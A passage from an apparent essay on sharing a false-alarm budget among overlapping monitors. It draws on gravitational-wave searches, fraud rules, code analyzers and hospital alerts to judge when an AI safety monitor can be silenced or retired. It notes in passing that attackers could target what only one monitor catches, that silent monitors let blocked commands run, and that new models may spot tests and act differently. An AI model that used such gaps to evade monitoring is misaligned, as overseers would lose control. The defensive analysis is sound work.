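The whole budget is larger than one false alert a month. Searches for other kinds of burst have a separate target of one false alert a year. Four early-warning searches, which try to spot a merger up to a minute before it happens, each have a limit of one per four months, and the factor of 6 doesn't include them. If all four used their full allowance without overlap, they would add another false alert a month. In February 2025 the collaboration also gave a new pair of searches, for unusually light objects, their own trials factor of 2. Giving each new family of searches its own allowance avoids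 tightening the limits on existing ones, but the total budget grows with every family.

In a looser tier, each search can also send out "low-significance" alerts at a false-alarm rate of up to two a day. No trials factor applies, so the five merger searches together may produce ten false alarms a day. The collaboration can tolerate this because nobody checks these alerts by hand, and it sets stricter limits only for alerts that take up its experts' time.

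### What a search gives up by sharing

A stricter limit costs each search some detections, and the formulas that Trevor and colleagues use for PyCBC allow a rough estimate. They measure a candidate's strength by its signal-to-noise ratio, ρ. The number of noise candidates above ρ falls roughly as exp(−6ρ), and the number of real signals above ρ falls as 1/ρ³. Dividing a search's allowance by N therefore raises its threshold by

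ln(N)/6.

For N = 6 this is 0.30. If the threshold rises from 8.5 to 8.8, a typical level for faint candidates, the search keeps (8.5/8.8)³ of its detections and loses about 10%. Each existing search loses only about 1% of its detections when the number of shares goes from five to six. A new search is worth its share if it alone finds more than about 1% of the signals. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because noise falls off more slowly for heavy black holes, which produce most of the detections.

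AI monitors may lose more detections by sharing a budget than gravitational-wave searches do. A search limited to one-sixth of the budget needs only a slightly higher threshold, because noise becomes rare so quickly as the threshold rises. A monitor whose harmless items have a long tail of high scores would have to raise its threshold much further for the same reduction in false alarms.

### The false alarms barely overlap

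A trials factor is in principle too strict for searches with similar targets, but Banagiri and colleagues' measurements suggest that the difference is small. They ran GstLAL and PyCBC on about six months of data altered to contain no real signals. At a limit of two false alarms a day, GstLAL produced 256 and PyCBC 348, with 12 in common. Together they produced 592 distinct false alarms, 2% fewer than the sum of 604, so the correct trials factor for this pair would be about 1.96 instead of 2.

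Those 12 shared alarms are still far more than chance would produce, since two unrelated searches would almost never raise an alarm within the same second. The searches must therefore react to some of the same noise. But the overlap would have to be much heavier for an operator to recover a useful part of the budget. It could also be different at the stricter limit for significant alerts, where there is much less noise to measure.

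The record of actual alerts supports the same conclusion. Two catalogues from the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations, *GWTC-4.0* (2025) and *GWTC-5.0* (2026), cover the first two parts of the latest run and report what happened to the significant alerts.

| | May 2023 to January 2024 | April 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant alerts | 93 | 114 |
| Retracted | 11 | 9 |
| Retracted, from early-warning searches | 4 | 3 |
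| Retracted, significant in only one search | 7 | 6 |
| Not retracted, but probably noise on reanalysis | 2 | 5 |

About 20 alerts were probably false, not counting the early-warning alerts. The two periods total about 17 months, so the target allowed about 17 false alerts, or fewer if we subtract the time when the detectors were off. If the searches had shared most of their false alarms, the total should have been well below the target, but it seems to have reached the target and perhaps slightly exceeded it.

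Errors in the estimated false-alarm rates could explain an excess. In one case, GstLAL estimated a candidate's false-alarm rate at less than one per 100,000 years. After the search had collected more noise for comparison, the estimate rose to roughly one per 35 days, about a million times higher. A Bonferroni correction does not protect against this kind of error.

Including the early-warning alerts, about 13% of the 207 significant alerts were probably false. LIGO-Virgo (2019) had aimed for about 10% across all public alerts. Even 13% is far lower than the rate for the monitor in the first section, where more than 99% of alarms were false. The detectors now pick up more than one merger a week, so with false alerts limited to one a month, most alerts are real.

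The low-significance alerts suggest what astronomers would gain from a larger false-alarm budget. Later reanalysis found 191 candidates with a false-alarm rate below one a year in at least one search. About 20 of them had not triggered a significant alert, though all except three of those were among the roughly 3,300 low-significance alerts sent out. Astronomers who followed up every low-significance alert would have found about one of these clear signals per 200 alerts, along with some fainter candidates that were probably real.

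### Why a lone alarm is hard to judge

All 13 of the retracted alerts from ordinary merger searches were significant in only one search. None reappeared in the later reanalysis, even at a threshold of two false alarms a day, so the experts were probably right to retract them. These retractions alone don't show that the collaboration should ignore every alert that a second search doesn't support.

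But a search is only worth running for the signals that no other search finds. The catalogues don't report how many genuine alerts were significant in only one search when they were issued, so these figures can't show how likely an alert from only one search is to be false.

Two candidates from the first period show how differently an alarm from a single search can turn out. GstLAL alone found GW230630_070659, with a false-alarm rate of about one in two years. Experts later found excess power in both LIGO detectors that didn't fit a merger, and concluded that the instruments had probably caused it. GstLAL alone also found GW231029_111508, with a false-alarm rate of about one in 19,000 years. Only one LIGO detector was running at the time, and the other searches in the catalogue don't look for short signals from such heavy systems in a single detector, so their failure to find it wasn't evidence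 against it.

In earlier catalogues, the collaboration kept a cWB candidate only if a template search had registered something at the same time. *GWTC-4.0* dropped this condition. cWB can find signals that the templates describe badly, such as mergers with unusual spins or elongated orbits, and a template search may well miss these.

### A joint probability that a signal is real

Banagiri and colleagues propose a replacement for the trials factor that takes all of this into account. Instead of giving each search its own limit, they calculate a single probability that a candidate is real from the results of all the searches together:

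probability = S × s(x) / [S × s(x) + N × n(x)].

Here x is the candidate's results from every search, including those that found nothing. S and N are the expected numbers of real signals and noise candidates, s(x) is how often a real signal would produce those results, and n(x) is how often noise would. The ratio s(x)/n(x) is the likelihood ratio from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, computed from all the searches together.

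The first test of the method used a toy model with 1,000 short stretches of data, each consisting of four random numbers. About a quarter of the stretches contained a signal, which added 3 to one of the four numbers. One search read only the first two numbers and another read only the last two, so each could detect only about half of the signals. From simulated examples, the joint method learned that a real signal usually shows up in one search but not the other, and it corrected for this when estimating the total number of signals.

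A second pair of toy searches overlapped much more. One used all four numbers. The other used only the largest, which biased its estimate of the number of signals, and the joint method corrected that too. These tests measured how well the method counts signals, not how many it would detect on a fixed false-alarm budget, so they aren't evidence that it detects more signals than separate limits would.

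GstLAL and PyCBC are much more alike than the two toy searches that split the data. Banagiri and colleagues found that an alarm from both was about 104 times as likely to come from a simulated signal as from noise. An alarm from GstLAL alone was 2.8 times as likely to come from noise as from a signal, and one from PyCBC alone was 3.9 times as likely. Applying their method to 553 real candidates, they estimated that about 53 were signals. At that proportion, and ignoring each candidate's strength, a joint alarm has about a 92% chance of being real, compared with 4% for GstLAL alone and 3% for PyCBC alone.

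A strong candidate can still overcome these odds, and several that GstLAL alone had found came out above 99%. In total, 41 candidates reached at least 50%, including 15 that had not reached that level in any search in the existing catalogue.

Three catalogued candidates fell below 1%, including GW190707_093326. Both searches had given that candidate a false-alarm rate below one per 100,000 years, so it was almost certainly real. Its low probability is a reason for caution about the method. Banagiri and colleagues had only 12 shared false alarms from which to learn what joint noise looks like, and they say their individual probabilities are not reliable. They describe the work as an illustration and estimate that a proper version would need roughly 10 to 100 times as much simulated noise.

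An operator of AI monitors would have the opposite problem, with plenty of harmless traffic for estimating n(x) but few labeled harmful cases for estimating s(x).

### Leave-one-out credit on real alerts

Both catalogues list the false-alarm rate that each of four searches gave to each candidate, so we can count the candidates that would be lost if any one search were removed. SPIIR isn't included because it runs only on live data. The counts below use a limit of one false alarm a year for each search and leave out the candidate that the instruments probably caused.

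In the first period, 16 of 86 signals were below the limit in only one search: six in GstLAL, four in PyCBC, four in cWB and two in MBTA. In the second, 17 of 105 were, according to the table in *GWTC-5.0*: seven in GstLAL, six in PyCBC, three in cWB and one in MBTA. The next table combines the two periods. Its last column assumes that the removed search's budget is split equally among the other three, which raises each one's limit from 1 to 1.33 false alarms a year.

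| Search | Signals found | Shapley credit | Found by no other search | Net loss if the others share its budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GstLAL | 169 | 63.0 | 13 | 11 |
| PyCBC | 161 | 57.8 | 10 | 8 |
| MBTA | 128 | 39.0 | 3 | 2 |
| cWB | 96 | 31.2 | 7 | 4 |

MBTA found a third more signals than cWB and has more Shapley credit, but removing MBTA would lose only three signals, while removing cWB would lose seven. MBTA uses templates, as GstLAL and PyCBC do, so it mostly finds the same signals. cWB works differently and misses many signals that the others catch, but it also finds some that they miss. These counts are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

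Removing any one search would reduce the number of detections, even if the others took over its budget. Removing cWB, for example, would lose seven signals. The larger budget would loosen the limit for the remaining searches, so PyCBC would recover one of the seven, and GstLAL and MBTA would each add a candidate that had just missed the old limit, for a net loss of four.

Unequal shares would have helped only slightly. If half of cWB's allowance had gone to GstLAL, GstLAL would have added four candidates, perhaps three of them real, and cWB would have lost one. This gain of about 1% comes from an exchange chosen after seeing the results. The theory of weights predicts a small gain when every monitor is reasonably good.

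Not every search covered all of the data, which strongly affects the credits. cWB has no results for the 27 signals that arrived while only one LIGO detector was running, so it found 96 of the 164 signals it could have found. Six of GstLAL's 13 lone signals and two of PyCBC's ten also come from those times. When both LIGO detectors were running, PyCBC found eight signals alone, GstLAL seven, cWB seven and MBTA three. GstLAL's lead therefore comes from working when other searches can't, which is a good reason to keep it but little evidence of which search is better on the same data.

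The ranking also depends on the limit. The catalogues separately count candidates whose estimated probability of being real is above one half in at least one search, which is a much looser standard. Of those 290 candidates, 92 meet it in only one search: 38 in PyCBC, 25 in MBTA, 19 in GstLAL and ten in cWB. Under this standard, MBTA moves from last place to second. An operator who computes leave-one-out credit at one threshold and then runs the monitors at another may remove the wrong monitor.

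Some of the lone signals are probably noise, which would make all of these credits too high. Four searches with one false alarm a year each should produce at most about three false alarms in the second period. But *GWTC-5.0* estimates that only about 88% of its 104 best candidates are real, which would mean about 13 are false, and this is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If 13 is right and most of the false candidates are among the 17 lone ones, the searches duplicate each other even more than the table suggests. The counts for the first period may also have changed since the August 2025 draft used here, because the collaboration has reanalysed that period's data with newer versions of GstLAL and PyCBC.

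### Black holes don't adapt

Astronomers can measure false alarms without labeling anything. A real gravitational wave reaches all the detectors within a fraction of a second, so researchers shift one detector's data in time by more than that. Any match between the detectors must then be noise. Each new shift yields another set of pure noise, which lets PyCBC estimate false-alarm rates as low as one in 100 years.

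AI operators have no such method, but they hardly need one, because their budgets allow many false alarms a day and a few days of ordinary traffic is usually enough to measure the rate. Both fields also have to handle changing conditions. Detector noise can change suddenly, and PyCBC now refits its noise model every day to the previous 20 days of data. An operator could similarly recalibrate a monitor on recent traffic.

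The bigger difference is in how well each field can measure detection. Physicists can calculate what a merger should look like, add simulated signals to real data and count how many each search finds. Trevor and colleagues tested PyCBC on 2,495 simulated signals from times when two detectors were running. The new version found 1,979 and the previous one 1,262, a clear improvement. By contrast, Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous commands for testing its coding monitor.

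Simulated signals remain useful because black holes don't adapt to the searches. The collaboration can publish every threshold and every signal that each search missed without changing what the next merger looks like. If an AI developer published the same information about its monitors, attackers could work out which requests only one monitor catches and concentrate on getting past that monitor.

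## When to retire a monitor

A monitor should lose its share of the false-alarm budget when the harm that only it catches is less than the additional harm other monitors could catch with the same false alarms.

Suppose a service handles a million items a day, ten of them harmful. Monitor B raises 200 false alarms a day on items that no other monitor flags, and once every ten days it catches a harmful item that the others miss. If the operator turned off B and let monitor C raise 200 more false alarms a day instead, C would catch one more harmful item every four days. Over a year, the swap would lose about 37 detections and gain about 91. But if the harmful items only B catches were three times as severe as the extra ones C would catch, B's 37 detections would be worth about 110 of C's, which is more than the 91 gained, so the operator should keep B.

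The operator could also tighten B's threshold. At a threshold where only 20 of its false alarms are new, B might still catch one of these items every 15 days, and the budget for the other 180 could go to C.

| Option | B's new detections per day | C's extra detections per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B as it is | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Silence B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tighten B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

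Tightening the threshold works better here than retiring the monitor, so a monitor with a poor record may only need a stricter threshold. It should be retired only if its exchange rate is poor at every threshold.

If no other monitor can make good use of B's share of the false-alarm budget, the operator has to decide whether B's detections are worth the reviewers' time. Each new detection by B comes with 2,000 new false alarms, which take 167 hours to review at five minutes each. That much review may be justified to stop a bioweapons plot but not to stop spam.

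### Silencing a monitor or switching it off

Silencing B frees its whole share of the false-alarm budget. Switching it off as well saves the cost of running it, but the operator loses its scores. A probe costs almost nothing to run, so there is little reason to switch it off. A language-model monitor that costs a tenth of a cent per item would cost $1,000 a day on this traffic. The operator could silence it and run it on a random 5% of items for $50 a day.

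A monitor that rarely raises an alarm uses hardly any of the budget, so retiring it saves reviewers almost no time. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied about 130,000 intrusion-detection rules that a security company used to watch hundreds of networks. In nine years of logs, 85% of the rules never raised an alert, so deleting them would have saved analysts no review time. Some of these rules may be newer than the logs, which end in 2018.

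About 0.5% of the rules produced more than 80% of the 62 million alerts. But a similarly small share led to more than 80% of the incidents that analysts thought worth investigating, so some of the noisiest rules were probably also among the most useful. According to *Alert Alchemy*, which draws on interviews with 17 security professionals, alert and false-positive counts are among the main factors in how teams manage their rules. An operator can't tell from those counts alone which rules to retire.

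### How many harmful cases it takes

A test in which monitor B catches nothing that the others miss does not prove that B is redundant. If B alone catches a share u of harmful items, the chance of seeing no such catch in n independent harmful items is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for u gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. After 60 harmful items with no such catch, B could still be the only monitor that catches 5% of harmful items.

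| Independent harmful cases | Upper limit if B alone catches none | Upper limit if B alone catches one |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 120 | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

How low the limit must be depends on how much another monitor could catch with the same false alarms. In the example, C would catch another 2.5% of the harmful items, so about 120 cases with no unique catch would justify silencing B. But B alone catches 1% of harmful items, and at that rate it would have no unique catch in 120 cases only about 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of justifying silencing B, the operator would need roughly 475 cases and could allow up to six unique catches among them.

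Few operators have that many, so insisting on 95% confidence would often leave alarms with B that C could use better. It makes more sense to act on the best estimate for steps that are easy to reverse, such as tightening a threshold, and to require stronger evidence before switching a monitor off for good.

The calculation also treats C's gain as known, but the operator has to estimate that too. McNemar's test, a paired comparison, accounts for uncertainty in both the gain and the loss from the swap. The operator runs the current and proposed arrangements on the same harmful cases and ignores every case that both catch or both miss. If the arrangements are equally good, each remaining case is equally likely to have been caught by either one.

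Suppose an operator tests the current and proposed arrangements on the same 400 cases. The current one catches 280 and the proposed one catches 286, with 4 cases caught only by the current one and 10 only by the proposed one. If the two were equally good at detection, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18% of the time, so this isn't firm evidence that the swap helps. But the 95% interval for the change in detection runs from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 3.3, so a large loss is unlikely. With a separate set of 400 cases for each arrangement, the interval would have run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 8.

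Pairing requires recorded attacks, because testers who adapt to the system in front of them, as they did before and after Anthropic replaced two classifiers with one, don't produce matching cases. McNemar's test also gives every case the same weight, so the operator should read the 14 cases to see whether the four losses are worse than the ten gains. If the operator silences B without loosening anything else, detections can only fall, so the right measure is the upper limit on B's unique share, not McNemar's test.

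All of these calculations need independent cases, and variants of one attack are not independent. Suppose testers write 20 attacks and reword each 15 times. The 300 cases seem to limit B's unique share to 1%. But if a monitor that misses one wording also misses the other 14, there are really only 20 cases and the limit is about 14%. In general, groups of m variants whose results have a correlation of ρ are worth about

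n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 cases are worth about 38, and the limit is about 8%. No number of variants covers a kind of attack that the testers never tried, and in the experiment with seven safeguards, the guard model's value depended heavily on which family of attacks the testers used.

### What happened when others switched alerts off

Fraud detection is the closest parallel. Banks and merchants run many overlapping rules that accept a payment, block it or send it to a human reviewer. In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) built a program that searches for a smaller set of rules. They tried it on six months of payments at two online merchants, choosing the rules on earlier months and testing them on a later one. At the first merchant, the program switched off about half of the 193 rules and kept 95% of the original detection rate.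 At the second, it switched off about 80% and kept the false-positive rate low.

These results suggest that old collections of rules contain many that add little. But keeping 95% of the original detection rate could still let through one in 20 of the frauds the old system caught. The tests also replayed past payments, so fraudsters had no chance to notice that a rule was missing and exploit the gap.

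The method of choosing rules mattered too. A greedy search, which started with the optional rules off and turned them on one at a time, exceeded its false-positive limit in two of the second merchant's four test periods.

Aparício and colleagues also point out that switching off a rule can disable others. Some rules put customers on a blacklist, and others block anyone on it. If the operator switches off a rule of the first type, the blocking rules have fewer names to match. Similarly, a test on single prompts could understate the value of an AI monitor whose alarms lead to account bans, because removing the monitor also lets through later requests from the accounts it would have banned.

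Google has a standing rule for disabling noisy code analyzers. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes a platform that uses 146 analyzers to look for mistakes in about 50,000 code changes a day. Programmers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. If an analyzer's ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks rises above 10%, the platform's team disables it until its authors improve it. The team has rarely had to disable one permanently. Across the platform, programmers clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day.

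An operator of AI monitors could copy Google's practice of sending a noisy monitor back to its developers, but not the 10% limit. If ten of a day's million items are harmful, the limit would allow a monitor that catches eight of them less than one false alarm that day. Google's rule also judges each analyzer separately, so two identical ones could both pass. It is based on how programmers react, not on how many bugs get through after an analyzer is removed.

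People's reactions to a warning can be wrong. About once a week, a programmer marked one of Google's code checks "Not useful", and in every case the check was right and the programmer had misunderstood it. The complaints stopped after the check's developers reworded the warning.

Doctors also dismiss warnings they should heed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug-interaction warnings that doctors and other prescribers had overridden, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode warnings most often, so the share may differ for others. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that 84% of overrides in intensive care were appropriate. Before retiring a monitor because reviewers keep closing its cases, an operator should have someone else re-examine a sample of them.

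Asking experts may not settle which alerts to drop either. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists which of 24 drug-interaction alerts a Dutch hospital could safely turn off. These were the alerts that doctors there overrode most often, and they made up 72% of all overridden interaction alerts in a month. Most of the experts wanted to turn some off, but even the most popular choice had the support of only 13 of the 24 respondents.

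Doctors often had good reasons to disagree. Some knew a drug interaction well or already monitored patients for it, while colleagues in other departments did not. A monitor can likewise be redundant in one product but essential in another. An operator might silence a cyberattack monitor in a chat service where a second monitor covers the same requests, but keep its alarms on in a coding agent where no other monitor covers them.

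The best evidence that fewer alerts can improve safety comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. In *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2024) limited drug-interaction alerts to combinations that posed a high risk in intensive care. All nine units switched, in random order, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't yet. Among 9,887 patients, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations after the switch (95% interval 5% to 18%).

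This is only partly a test of removing alerts. Five of the units already had interaction alerts, but the change added alerts in the other four, which had none. The main result also measures risky prescriptions, not injuries to patients. Few studies of such software measure injuries directly. *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support*, a review of studies in primary and long-term care, lists only five whose main outcome was harm to patients or the risk of it.

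A hospital can decide in advance what would count as harm from reducing alarms. McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, set out to halve one type of oxygen alarm, from 14 to 7 per patient-hour. They also tracked how long the babies' oxygen stayed in the target range, to check that care didn't get worse. An AI operator could similarly track harmful items found through user reports or random review after retiring a monitor. When harm is rare, though, those counts may be too small to reveal anything but a drastic increase.

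### Keeping a redundant monitor without its alarms

A redundant monitor serves as a backup, and it may also catch misbehavior by a new AI model that the remaining monitors would miss. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

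Tests from before a model change may also be misleading. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, test environments that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A new model might then behave differently in the test than in real use, and the operator could no longer use the test to determine which monitors catch its real misbehavior.

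These are good reasons to keep a monitor running, but they only weakly justify letting it keep raising alarms. With silent logging, the monitor scores traffic as before and the operator stores the scores, but no alarm reaches a reviewer or user. The operator can still look up what the monitor would have flagged, search past traffic after an incident, and turn the alarms back on within minutes. Storing scores is better than storing only yes-or-no verdicts, because the operator may later want a different threshold.

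However, a silent monitor only logs the agent commands it would otherwise have blocked, so they still run. People also respond less to warnings that don't interrupt them. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians were much more responsive to reminders that interrupted them, and argued against disabling the interruptions.

A new problem may not show up quickly in the log either. If attackers found a method that gets past every monitor except B and used it five times a day, the number of items that only B flags would rise from about 200 a day to 205. Chance alone moves that number by about 14 a day, so the extra items would take about a month to add up to twice the random variation over the same period. By then, about 160 harmful items would have got through. Ordinary changes in traffic would make the delay longer. A campaign of 100 attacks a day,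 though, would stand out on the first day.

The operator can shorten the delay by having someone read each day's ten highest-scoring items that only B flags. That takes 50 minutes a day and uses a twentieth of the false alarms B previously added.

### Retiring a monitor in stages

An operator can retire a monitor in four stages, first silencing its alarms and eventually removing it, gathering more evidence as the steps become harder to reverse. The operator should retire one monitor at a time, because two near-duplicates can each look worthless while the other is running.

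1. **Cut the weight.** Halve B's false-alarm rate and give the freed budget to the monitor with the best exchange rate. Keep logging the items B would have flagged at its old threshold. Show B's developers the false alarms, in case they can fix the monitor.
2. **Log silently.** Turn off B's remaining alarms and have reviewers read a random sample of the items that only B would have flagged. In the example there are 200 of these a day. If 2,400 reviews turn up nothing harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that B would add less than one detection every four days, which is what C gains from the same budget. At 40 reviews a day this takes two months and 200 hours of work.
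3. **Retest on new threats and models.** Run B and the remaining monitors on recent attacks, including some that testers have revised until they get past the remaining monitors. Count each attack method once, however many versions there are. Repeat the test on the next version of the AI model before its release.
4. **Remove.** Switch B off if its log is no longer worth the running cost. Keep the program, its thresholds and its test results. If B is a probe, keep the training data too, because its developers will have to retrain it for any other AI model.

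The silent stage samples the harm that actually reaches the service, so it is worthwhile even for an operator with plenty of test cases. If the reviewers find one harmful item, the operator needs about 3,800 reviews in total to reach the same limit, provided they don't find a second.

Some monitors shouldn't go through these stages at the normal pace. If B watches for a rare threat that could kill many people, two months of silence may pass without an attempt, and the 2,400 reviews will mostly show that nobody tried. The operator should then rely on the retests instead and leave B's alarms on at a strict threshold until the tests include enough separate attack methods to rule out a serious loss.

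Before switching B off, the operator should write down the conditions for bringing it back. B should return if the monitor that duplicates it fails, is retrained or has its threshold changed, since the old overlap figures no longer apply. It should also return if the stored copy of B flags a harmful item that got past the remaining monitors, or if a retest shows that B now catches more than was gained by giving its budget to another monitor. In the example, B would have to catch more than 2.5% of the harmful cases, weighted by severity, to meet this last condition.

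B's old threshold may produce far more false alarms on new traffic, so B should normally return with its alarms off for a few days while the operator recalibrates all the monitors together. During an attack that only B can catch, the operator should turn B's alarms on immediately and accept going over the false-alarm budget until the recalibration is done.
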